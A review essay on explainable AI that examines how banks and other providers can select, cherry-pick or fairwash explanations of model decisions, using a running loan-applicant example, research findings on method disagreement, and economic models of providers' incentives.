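# Whom explanations serve in explainable AI: the interests of providers and the understanding of users

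## Who explains an AI decision, to whom, and for what purpose

The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. These are needed because many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read. A bank can know that its model predicts well and still be unable to tell, from the model alone, why one applicant scored badly. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) trace the term to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, but point out that the medical system MYCIN already had an explanation component in the 1970s.

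Suppose Alice applies to her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank uses a model to estimate from her details how likely she is to repay, and it turns her down because her score falls below its cut-off. When she asks why, someone has to write an answer, usually the bank.

Credit decisions are a common example in the field, and still a realistic one. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts adoption of classical machine learning, which includes credit scoring, at 75%, slightly ahead of generative AI at 71%. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the FCA, the British financial regulator, tested different ways of explaining an algorithm's part in consumer credit decisions.

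### The parties

Several people and organisations have a part in Alice's case:

- The builder develops the model and the system around it. This may be the bank or a software company that sells to banks.
- The deployer puts the system to use. Here that is the bank.
- The decision subject is the person about whom the system makes or supports a decision: Alice.
- The explanation provider produces the explanation and hands it over. Usually this is the builder or the deployer.
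- The explanation recipient gets the explanation. Alice is one, but so is the loan officer who sees the score on a screen.
- An examiner investigates the system or its explanations, for Alice or for the public. A financial regulator or an ombudsman would do this.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the bank further into the customer-facing staff who operate the system and the senior staff who decide what a given score leads to. They also add the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, instead merge builder and deployer into one "creator", on the grounds that their interests typically align.

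That merger is reasonable when we consider incentives, but less so when we consider knowledge. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, a third of all AI uses came from third parties, and 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from others. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the survey's 2026 edition that outside suppliers' AI is now present in more than half of the systems that matter most to the firms. A bank may therefore be explaining something it does not fully understand, and Alice would struggle to tell whether a bad explanation was an honest attempt or a self-serving one.

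An internal explainer is a provider that belongs to an organisation that builds or deploys the system, so the bank and its software supplier both count as internal. An external explainer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a researcher, is outside those organisations. An ombudsman can first receive the bank's explanation as an examiner and then, as an external explainer, tell Alice how to interpret it.

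Some of the literature classifies the people who receive explanations as internal or external. Martens and colleagues class regulators and auditors as "external stakeholders". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes end users inside an organisation, such as developers, from external customers. These labels do not identify who wrote the explanation.

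### What an explanation looks like

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. Suppose the bank scored applicants with a single sum:

score = 20 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + 3 × (years in current job) − 15 × (missed payments in the past two years)

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points. Alice gets 56 points for earning €2,800 a month and 6 for two years in her job, and loses 15 for one missed payment. Her score is 47, so the bank refuses her the loan. She can check the arithmetic and object to any rule she thinks is unfair. Phillips and colleagues call scoring models like this one self-interpretable, because the model is itself the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether a bank gives up accuracy by using one.

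Alice's bank uses a more complex model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees over dozens of inputs. This technique, called gradient boosting, was the most common model type in the Bank of England's survey, at 32% of uses. Nobody can read the resulting model, so the bank runs additional software that computes an explanation after the fact, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. The scorecard is still useful for showing how the common explanation methods work.

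A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the average output for a reference group, such as last year's applicants. It then replaces the group's details with Alice's, one input at a time, and records how much the output changes. If the average applicant earns €3,500, has four years in the job and 0.4 missed payments, the average score is 70 + 12 − 6 = 76. Alice's income lowers this by 14 points, her payment record by 9 and her short time in the job by 6, giving her score of 47. The order of replacement doesn't matter here because the score is a plain sum, but it can matter in a model built from trees, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order.

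LIME, another widely used attribution method, varies Alice's details, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour for cases similar to hers. The weights in this sum are the explanation. A letter to Alice based on either method would read something like "your low income was the main reason".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, usually the smallest change the software can find. Alice would have got the loan if she had earned €3,450, had not missed a payment, or had spent five more years in her job. Each of these explanations is true of the same model, and which change is "smallest" depends on how one compares a salary with a missed payment.

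British financial firms tend to use attribution methods to explain their AI. The Bank of England found that 81% of firms already using AI in 2024 used some explainability method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP.

The methods also provide different information. The attribution shows Alice that her income counted against her most, but not how much more she would need to earn. The counterfactual gives her a target but leaves out everything else that went into the score. People may fill such gaps themselves. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that participants generally interpreted what an explanation stated correctly, and traced how misunderstanding arises when people look for something the explanation does not contain.

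An explanation can legitimately leave things out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concludes that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes out of a great many. A letter listing all the model's inputs would be useless to Alice. But someone has to choose what goes into the short letter, and in her case that is the bank.

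### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Whether that matters depends on what the bank and Alice each want. Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when provider and recipient want the same thing from the explanation. Debugging is the clearest case. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) gives the example of an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies, but an explanation shows that it may be relying on snow in the background. The engineers want to know this, and no one involved gains by hiding it.

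In an adversarial context, the parties have opposing interests in what the explanation says. Suppose Alice suspects discrimination and wants to contest the refusal. The bank can foresee that she may use whatever it writes in a complaint. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank then has an incentive to make the decision impossible to contest and none to give her true insight into the model. Their argument does not show how often banks act on these incentives.

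Medical decision support falls between cooperation and conflict. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it, and Bordt and colleagues consider this cooperative "to a degree". But the company also sells the system, and if a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and a patient is harmed, the company and the doctor may each prefer an explanation that blames the other.

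The loan case is also partly cooperative. In a plain-language account of the same work, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contrast an applicant who wants as much money as possible at the lowest rate with a bank that maximises profit. But the bank profits by lending to people who repay, so if Alice could become such a person by next year, both sides gain when she learns how. It seems better to label questions, rather than pairs of people, as cooperative or adversarial. Alice may ask the bank what she should do differently, which is largely a cooperative question, and in the same letter ask whether it was entitled to refuse her, which is an adversarial one.

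### What each side wants

Alice may want to understand the decision or find grounds to contest it. Or she may want to do better next time, which the literature calls recourse. Yeung and Weller, in *Transparency theory for data-driven decision making*, contrast people like her, who want to judge whether a particular decision was accurate and fair, with developers, who want to know how the whole system works so they can repair it. The loan officer needs to decide whether to rely on the score or overrule it.

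One explanation will not serve all of these purposes. Telling a rejected applicant "You needed €650 more a month" helps them prepare to apply again next year, but it is almost useless as evidence of discrimination.

The field has been fairly open about providers' own aims in explaining AI decisions. Martens and colleagues list five purposes for AI explanations, the first of which is to increase acceptance and the likelihood of adoption. NIST's 2020 draft of its principles had a category named "owner benefit" for explanations that benefit the system's operator. Inside Global Tech (2020) summarised the draft's example as a service that recommends films and explains each choice by what the customer has already watched. The final version instead describes explanations by purpose and style.

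Weller usefully separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. He lists eight goals for explanations. Six of them, including debugging, safety testing and letting a person challenge a credit decision, are broadly good for society if the explanations are honest. In the other two, the user is the audience but the deployer is the beneficiary. The explanation is meant to make the user comfortable enough to keep using the system, or to lead her to some action, such as a purchase.

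The bank also has defensive aims. It wants to tell Alice what the law requires, but would rather not give her evidence she could use to sue. It wants to keep its model secret from competitors. It also worries that applicants will game the model by learning its criteria and appearing to meet them without becoming more likely to repay.

Some of these worries are legitimate. Martens and colleagues describe a card company whose explanations for flagged payments mention round amounts and sudden overseas transfers. Fraudsters learn to avoid both, and honest customers gain nothing from that kind of openness.

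It is less clear how much an explanation reveals. Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactuals can protect intellectual property because they need not reveal a model's inner workings. Martens and colleagues object that a sentence such as "with an income above $3,000 you would have been approved" discloses the bank's threshold. They can both be right, because one counterfactual reveals only one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, but a competitor who collects enough of them can start to reconstruct the model.

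The provider normally settles these trade-offs. Tomsett and colleagues wrote partly to help system owners plan for conflicting goals, and they assume that the owners "will ultimately decide" how explainable a system is, and to whom.

### Faithfulness and trust

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the system reached its output. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the bank's letter is unfaithful if it cites "employment stability" and the model does not use it. Phillips and colleagues treat faithfulness as separate from whether people understand the explanation and whether the decision was right. An explanation of a wrong decision can be faithful, and Alice needs a faithful one if the bank has made a mistake.

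Weller recalls a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. People let them in 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Being refused a loan is more serious than letting someone make a few photocopies first, so the result may not carry over to Alice. Still, an explanation can evidently persuade people without containing any information, and Weller worries that a deployer might use one like this to soothe its users.

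Weller sets a stricter standard for faithfulness, requiring an explanation to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". Martens and colleagues give another example that shows the difference. A bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan combined. It does not tell her that being a man would have been enough on its own. The explanation is faithful by the ordinary definition because it is true of the model, but not by Weller's, because it hides an important detail.

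Much of the field hopes that explanations will produce trust. Miller describes the "running hypothesis" that people who understand a system will therefore trust it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions of explainable AI, some of which name trusted decisions as an aim in itself. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Appropriate trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. If the bank's model is usually right about salaried applicants and often wrong about the self-employed, a loan officer with appropriate trust follows it for the salaried and checks it for the rest. An explanation that led her to follow it for every applicant would increase her trust but make her decisions about the self-employed worse.

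An explanation that is faithful to the model can still lead to poor decisions if it does not suit its reader. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who gets SHAP scores for twenty features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved his lending, even though the scores may be entirely faithful. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations that did not suit the reader led to inappropriate reliance, even though their evidence was technically correct.

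Bordt and colleagues set two conditions for an explanation to earn trust the way a human expert's does. The recipient, or someone acting for her, must be able to test it, and the exchange must last long enough that a provider who gives false explanations ends up worse off. The loan officer meets both conditions fairly well, since she sees many decisions and eventually learns which approved borrowers repaid. Alice gets one letter and cannot query the model.

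## Formal results: how much room a provider has to choose an explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so human choices determine what the explanation contains. By this argument, the bank could write Alice many honest letters and can choose the one that suits it. If only one honest letter were possible, the bank would have to send it or lie, and its own wishes would hardly matter.

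### Why there is no unique true reason

An explanation algorithm has access only to the model and its data, so even a well-intentioned provider can give an explanation that misses the real cause. Bordt and colleagues imagine a medical model whose data include age and blood pressure but not smoking. If smoking caused a patient's disease, the algorithm may name age instead.

An algorithm may not be able to find a single true reason for a model's decision. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who both earns less than €3,000 a month and has missed a payment. Alice earns €2,800 and has missed one. Consider an applicant who earns at least €3,000 and has never missed a payment. If we give him Alice's income, he still gets the loan. If we then add the missed payment, he loses it, so the payment looks like the whole reason. If we make the changes in the opposite order, the income looks like the whole reason.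 SHAP averages over both orders and assigns half of the effect to income and half to the missed payment. A counterfactual method returns whichever change it finds first, since either would have got Alice the loan. There is no fact about which of these answers is right, even though we know the whole rule.

Splitting the effect equally is a reasonable convention. SHAP takes it from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that the formula gives a single answer once someone defines what it means for an input to be "absent". But that definition is a modelling decision, and other conventions are reasonable too. The bank's actual model contains hundreds of trees full of rules like the one above.

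### Four choices that shape an explanation

According to Bordt and colleagues, a provider can vary the explanation algorithm, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference dataset.

An example using the Adult-Income data, from the 1994 US census, shows the effect of the explanation algorithm. A gradient boosted model trained on the data predicts from twelve features whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 87% accuracy. Four methods were used to explain its prediction for one person: SHAP, its variant interventional SHAP, LIME, and DiCE, a counterfactual program that can also score features. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE ranked capital gains highest.

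A specialist could object that these methods measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that this is their point. I think the objection and the reply are both correct.

The methods answer different questions, so a provider can choose both the question and the method unless someone tells it which question to answer.

Even after the provider has chosen a method, the explanation depends on the method's parameters. LIME's weights depend on how many varied copies of Alice's details it generates and how close to her case they have to be. The results of counterfactual methods depend on how they measure closeness. Researchers have developed principled defaults for some of these settings, and they can rule out methods that ignore the model, but many defensible combinations remain. On the German Credit data, a standard test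 set with twenty features per borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

Chance adds variation, because much of the software relies on random samples. Hwang and colleagues explained one loan refusal twice, using the same model and SHAP software. The first run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. How often this happens depends heavily on the data. With one type of neural network, two runs disagreed about the top feature in 42.9% of comparisons on a large credit dataset, while on two small datasets the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96–97% of runs. For tree models like the one at Alice's bank, software can compute SHAP values exactly, which removes much of this randomness but leaves the other choices in place.

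The decision boundary divides the applicants a model would approve from those it would refuse. Models that are about equally accurate can have different boundaries. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while the random forest had none.

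*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same fact. If equally good models disagree about an individual, the evidence does not favour the one the bank happened to use, and this can be grounds for overturning the decision. Builders can also take explanations into account when they shape the decision boundary. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets builders adjust the amount of disagreement. The explanations would be more consistent, but they could still all be misleading.

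Changing the reference dataset can change the main reason given for a refusal, even when the applicant, the scorecard and the decision stay the same. On the simple scorecard, Alice lost the most points, 14, for her income when compared with last year's average applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares her with applicants for small loans, who on average earn €2,900, have four years in the job and have missed 0.2 payments. She then loses only 2 points for her income, 6 for her time in the job and 12 for her missed payment, so the main reason is now the missed payment. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with an artificial dataset of two population groups. Switching the reference from one group to everybody moves almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.

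### How much explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They cared little whether the scores matched, since different methods use different scales. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

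Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If one method lists income, missed payments and time in job for Alice, and another lists income, age and savings, their agreement is 1/3. The team compared six methods across four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement about the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement about a simpler logistic regression.

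The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary heuristic, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Most choices among explanations are therefore probably innocent. But the lack of an established practice also helps a provider with something to hide, because its choice would not stand out.

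Counterfactuals vary at least as much. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one rejected applicant from the Australian Credit dataset. One, GeCo, found no explanation. DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, and SEDC changed only the bank account. CBR changed the bank account and the time at the current residence. The sparsest version of NICE changed four features, among them job status and savings, and WIT changed all fourteen, including sex. A provider could bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms.

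Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, found the same pattern beyond the single applicant, in more than 192,000 explanations from 12 methods and 40 datasets. A provider with several counterfactuals to choose from could generally include a feature it wanted to mention and leave out one it did not. The researchers also note that a counterfactual is always "correct" but may be useless to the person who receives it.

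Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider can exploit the freedom to choose an explanation without changing the model or its data. The provider can switch to another technique, change the parameters or implementation, or rerun a randomised algorithm until it gives a convenient answer. Switching techniques between customers is the riskiest, because giving one a chart and another a sentence may attract attention. Someone who controls the model can also alter it so that it still discriminates but its explanations look harmless.

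### What counts as cherry-picking

Since every explanation leaves something out, selection alone cannot be the offence. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a definition with three parts:

- The admissible set contains every explanation that the provider's models and methods produce for a given person. Each random seed of a randomised method counts as a separate method.
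- The utility function gives each explanation in the set a score, with higher scores for better explanations.
- The ranking orders the set by utility and uses a fixed rule to break ties.

An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is above 1, meaning that another explanation in the set comes before it.

In one example, a model refuses a loan to a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five counterfactuals would each have led to approval. One possible utility function is sparsity, which subtracts a point for each feature that changes. Another is proximity, the negative of the distance between the applicant and the counterfactual.

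| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Sparsity score (rank) | Proximity score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | −2 (1) | −1.044 (2) |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | −3 (2) | −1.500 (4) |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | −3 (3) | −1.025 (1) |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | −3 (4) | −1.470 (3) |
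| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | −4 (5) | −1.803 (5) |

Under sparsity, e1 ranks first because it changes only income and gender. It also reveals that gender affects the decision. A bank that has committed to sparsity but sends e3 instead is cherry-picking.

The bank can avoid the charge by claiming that it used proximity all along. To calculate the distance, Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest 1. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. For e3, income rises by 0.1, the job changes by 1 and age rises by 0.2, so the distance is √(0.01 + 1 + 0.04) = 1.025. For e1, income rises by 0.3 and gender changes by 1, so the distance is √(0.09 + 1) = 1.044. So e3 now ranks first, and the explanation does not mention gender. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The provider looks at the candidates and then discloses a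 respectable rule that happens to favour the one it wants, and outsiders can rarely detect this.

The margin is so small that adding one candidate can change which explanation ranks first. Suppose the software had found a sixth counterfactual with an income of €40,000, a permanent job and everything else unchanged. It would not rank first itself, but it would widen the income scale. The distances would become 1.020 for e1 and 1.022 for e3, so e1, the explanation that changes gender, would rank first again.

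The definition depends on a sound rule that the provider fixed before seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues leave each field to decide which rules are sound, which is hard. For example, a bank could adopt a written policy never to send counterfactuals that change gender. It would have a good reason, because a woman who wants a loan can't act on advice to be a man. Under that policy, the bank would choose e3 over e1 and would not be cherry-picking. But it would hide from her that she would have got the loan if she were a man, which is the fact she most needs if she wants to contest the decision.

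### Matching every prediction and still misleading

A provider can also explain a whole model at once by presenting a simpler model that imitates it. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate and judge it by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. Fidelity differs from faithfulness, because two models can give the same output for every applicant but reach it in different ways.

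Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading. They distinguish features that users want a model to rely on from features that users think it must not use. An explanation is potentially misleading if it seems acceptable by this standard but the model is not. Their proof needs only a permitted feature, x₁, and a prohibited feature, x₂, that always have the same value in the population. The model approves a person when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation is a rule that approves a person when x₁ is at least 0. The two give the same output for everyone, so fidelity is 100%, but the model uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation mentions only the permitted one.

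This works because fidelity is measured only on people in the data. Only a person with a positive x₁ and a negative x₂ would reveal the difference between the model and the explanation, and the data contain no such person. One could invent such a person and query the model, but a fidelity score does not include that test.

Real features seldom match perfectly. A postcode, for example, gives only a partial indication of race. A second theorem covers such cases. It starts with a model that users would reject and says that an acceptable-looking, misleading explanation exists whenever

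L + 2R + A ≤ T.

Here L is the error of the best explanation of the model when any feature may be used. R is how often the actual model disagrees with the best acceptable model, which avoids the prohibited features. A is the accuracy lost by explaining that acceptable model in acceptable terms, and T is the most error that users will tolerate. If L is 1%, R is 2% and A is 1%, the left side comes to 6%, so users who accept an explanation with 94% fidelity can be misled. R is smaller when the permitted features are better proxies for the prohibited ones.

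Lakkaraju and Bastani also built such an explanation. Their model used race and gender to assess defendants for bail. The explanation mentioned neither, yet it matched the model's decisions in 98.2% of test cases. Most of the law students who saw it said they would trust the model. A provider could truthfully say "this rule reproduces 98% of our model's decisions", but not "our model follows this rule". The counterfactual e3, by contrast, is true of the model however the bank phrases it.

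The best-known use of this freedom is fairwashing, using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and presented a program, LaundryML, to show that the process can be automated. The program searches for lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model. It penalises a list for differing from the model's outputs, for being long, and for treating two groups unequally, measured as the difference between their rates of favourable outcomes. The provider can then choose from the resulting lists. On income data and criminal records, the program found lists that imitated the model closely but were considerably less unfair than the model.

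A surrogate with a high fidelity score can still conceal much of a model's unfairness. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate with 95% fidelity can disagree with the model about 50 of these 1,000 people. If it approves 50 of the women whom the model refused, its approval rates are 60% for men and 50% for women, which halves the gap to 10 points. With groups of equal size, each percentage point of lost fidelity can hide up to two points of the gap. Whether a short, readable list of rules can hide that much depends on the data.

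In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found that such surrogates also work for people who were not in the data used to build them, and even for other models. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If even the fairest-looking of these is clearly unfair, the provider has little room to make the model look fair.

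### How far the argument reaches

These results show what a provider could do, but not how often providers do it. The room for choice also differs from case to case. Bordt and colleagues themselves show that, for some people, different methods give very similar explanations.

Their argument concerns data in tables and explanations of single decisions. Krishna and colleagues found even stronger disagreement for text, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but two methods that score individual pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation.

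A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the explanation algorithm, its parameters and the reference group. The provider could then vary only the model itself, but that choice is hard to police. Bordt and colleagues ask on what grounds an examiner could call a bank's model the wrong one if it performs well on the bank's own data.

They expect directly readable models to be less open to manipulation but know of no research that has tested such models in an adversarial context. Goethals and colleagues see no manipulation problem with these models at present and leave the question to future work. The scorecard example suggests that readability helps only in part. The main reason for refusing Alice changed with the reference group, and any of three different single changes would have got her the loan, so a bank that writes a short letter still has to choose what to include.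 Alice could check that choice if she had the scorecard, but the model's simplicity would do little for her if the bank kept the scorecard secret.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial contexts. This seems too strong for applicants who want to know how to get a loan next time. Even if the bank chose a counterfactual for its own reasons, it still describes a change that would have led this model to approve the loan. It is much weaker evidence of whether the refusal was fair, because the applicant cannot infer anything from what it leaves out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies the same problem and warns that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power.

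Having many possible explanations can also benefit the recipient, if she sees more than one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularised counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one. Brughmans and colleagues point out that one applicant can raise her income while another can more easily pay off a debt, so a longer list is more likely to contain something that each can use. If the woman in the loan table received both e1 and e3, she would have a realistic route to a loan and a reason to suspect discrimination.

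Several counterfactuals can also be more robust than one. Leofante and Potyka (2024) show in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that reporting enough of them can guarantee robustness, but that the number required can be prohibitively large. They therefore use an algorithm to select a shorter, diverse list. A bank using this approach would again have to decide what counts as diverse, and a list of five ways to earn more or borrow less could still leave out gender.

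## Economic and ethical arguments: when a provider's interests depart from the user's

A bank that can choose among many honest explanations may pick one that misleads, the one that helps Alice most, or whichever its software produces first. To predict its choice, we need to know what it could gain or lose by giving a self-serving explanation.

### What a provider can gain

Goethals and colleagues list three motives: limiting liability, promoting beliefs and raising profit.

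After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could try to limit its liability by choosing an explanation that points to outside circumstances or human error. The explanation may be true, since accidents often have several causes, but it draws attention away from a design flaw that could cause the next crash.

To illustrate how explanations can be used to promote beliefs, Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The organisation publishes explanations that feature language skills and employment but leave out government support and community involvement. Readers may mistake these selected facts about one model for facts about immigration.

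Beliefs about who deserves a job can shape explanations too. A company that would rather not hire older people could tell young applicants which skill to learn and tell older ones to change something they can't. Testing the model's decisions for age discrimination would not detect this, because the discrimination happens after the decision.

The profit motive is easy to see in lending, because a lender also sets the interest rate. Suppose Alice could qualify for a loan at 9% by making a small change and at 6% by making a slightly larger one. The bank may prefer to tell her only about the small change.

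These scenarios are hypothetical. Avoiding liability seems the most common of the three motives, since any organisation that can be sued has it, while few banks have a view on immigration to promote. Goethals and colleagues add that some providers may select explanations for the public good, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that choice.

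### Explanations as advertising space

In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Goethals and colleagues (2023) propose a new way to make money from explanations. For example, an employer's model rejects a job applicant, and software works out that she would have got an interview if her CV had listed Python, a programming language. The employer sends this explanation to a platform, where advertisers bid for the space beside it in an auction of at most a tenth of a second. The applicant then sees the explanation next to an advertisement for a Python course, and the employer and the platform share the revenue.

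Greene and colleagues observe that companies rarely explain automated decisions to consumers, and suggest that this is because nobody has found a way to make money from it. The proposed advertising would give companies a financial reason to explain. The applicant would get an explanation she might never have received otherwise, and a convenient way to act on it.

But the employer would then earn more from some explanations than from others. Greene and colleagues imagine an applicant, Sally, who could get an interview by learning Python or by taking an MBA at a top business school. Learning Python would be much faster and cheaper. If business schools bid more than companies selling programming courses, the employer earns more by telling her to get the MBA.

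To estimate how much such choices could be worth, the team trained a credit model on the German Credit data and generated counterfactuals for 330 applicants. They assumed that four features, including housing and employment, were worth ten times as much to advertisers as the rest. They scaled the results up to the roughly 75.5 million credit card applications made in the United States each year. The last column shows their totals divided by that number.

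| Provider's strategy | Yearly revenue | Change | Revenue per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the software's standard settings | $4.5 million | – | 6 cents |
| Prefer explanations with valuable features | $9.4 million | +110% | 13 cents |
| Add an unnecessary valuable feature to explanations | $11.2 million | +151% | 15 cents |
| Reject more applicants | $14.7 million | +229% | 20 cents |
| Reject more applicants and add unnecessary features | $45.1 million | +907% | 60 cents |

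The large percentages represent small sums. Rejecting more applicants pays because people who have just been refused are more likely to click, but the calculation omits the profit a lender loses by turning away good borrowers, which would surely exceed 60 cents per application. The danger is greater where a rejection costs nothing, and Greene and colleagues mention companies that might advertise fake jobs in order to reject everyone. Choosing Sally's MBA over Python also costs the employer nothing, so even a few cents could tempt it.

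A provider could also charge for explanations, which would give it a reason to keep the free ones poor. Wang and Sax, in *Transparency-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, describe companies offering partial transparency, or help with gaming the algorithm, as a premium service. They give Tinder Concierge, from the dating app Tinder, as an early example.

### Why repeated dealings restrain a provider

A provider that wants to keep its customers has a reason not to mislead them. Greene and colleagues accept that this limits how far a company would go for advertising revenue.

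Suppose a software company earns €10 each time a loan officer uses its system, and after each use there is a 90% chance that she will use it again. On average she will use it nine more times, which is worth €90 to the company. If she has a 20% chance of noticing a misleading explanation, and would then stop using the system, misleading her once costs the company €18 on average. It should therefore be honest unless it would gain more than €18. In general, honesty pays when

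g < d × m × r / (1 − r),

where g is the gain from misleading the recipient, d the chance that she finds out, m the profit from each dealing and r the chance that she returns. If either d or r is zero, the right-hand side is zero and any gain makes misleading her worthwhile.

Alice is close to that case, because she has a single letter and cannot test it. The bank writes to thousands of other applicants, so it does have a public reputation to protect, but that reputation will suffer only if someone collects the letters and checks them.

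Repeated dealings also protect users better against false explanations than against selective ones. If Sally takes the MBA and gets her interview, the employer's advice was correct, and she has no reason to suspect that a Python course would have been enough.

When a provider's advice fails, an applicant can't easily tell whether the provider deceived her. Greene and colleagues warn that an applicant could spend years following a recommendation, only to find that the provider has since changed its model. An unscrupulous provider could exploit this, but it can also happen without any dishonesty. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the advice, they change the data on which the provider later refits its model. The new model may then refuse people who did exactly what the old one required.

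### A model in which full explanation harms consumers

If customers value explanations, competition might push companies to provide them. But a law requiring full explanation could harm consumers, as Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) show using game theory in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*.

Their model has three kinds of players:

- A policy-maker sets the level of explanation, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If a lender's model uses eight inputs, a letter covering six of them would be a high level and one covering two a low level. The policy-maker wants to maximise total welfare, meaning the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits.
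- Two competing firms choose the quality of their product, q, and then its price, p. Quality costs each firm βq².
- Each customer buys from whichever firm offers her more.

A customer's benefit from buying is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)x.

V is the value of having the product at all, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about quality. The last term is her loss from an explanation that doesn't suit her, where x is the distance between the kind of explanation she prefers and the kind the firm gives, and t is how much that distance bothers her.

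Suppose one bank explains its decisions with SHAP and another with LIME, and customers differ in which method they prefer. When explanations are partial, a customer who prefers SHAP will pay somewhat more to stay with the first bank. As the level of explanation, ξ, rises, the choice of method matters less to customers, and at full explanation it no longer matters. The banks then have nothing to set them apart, so each has to undercut the other's price to win customers.

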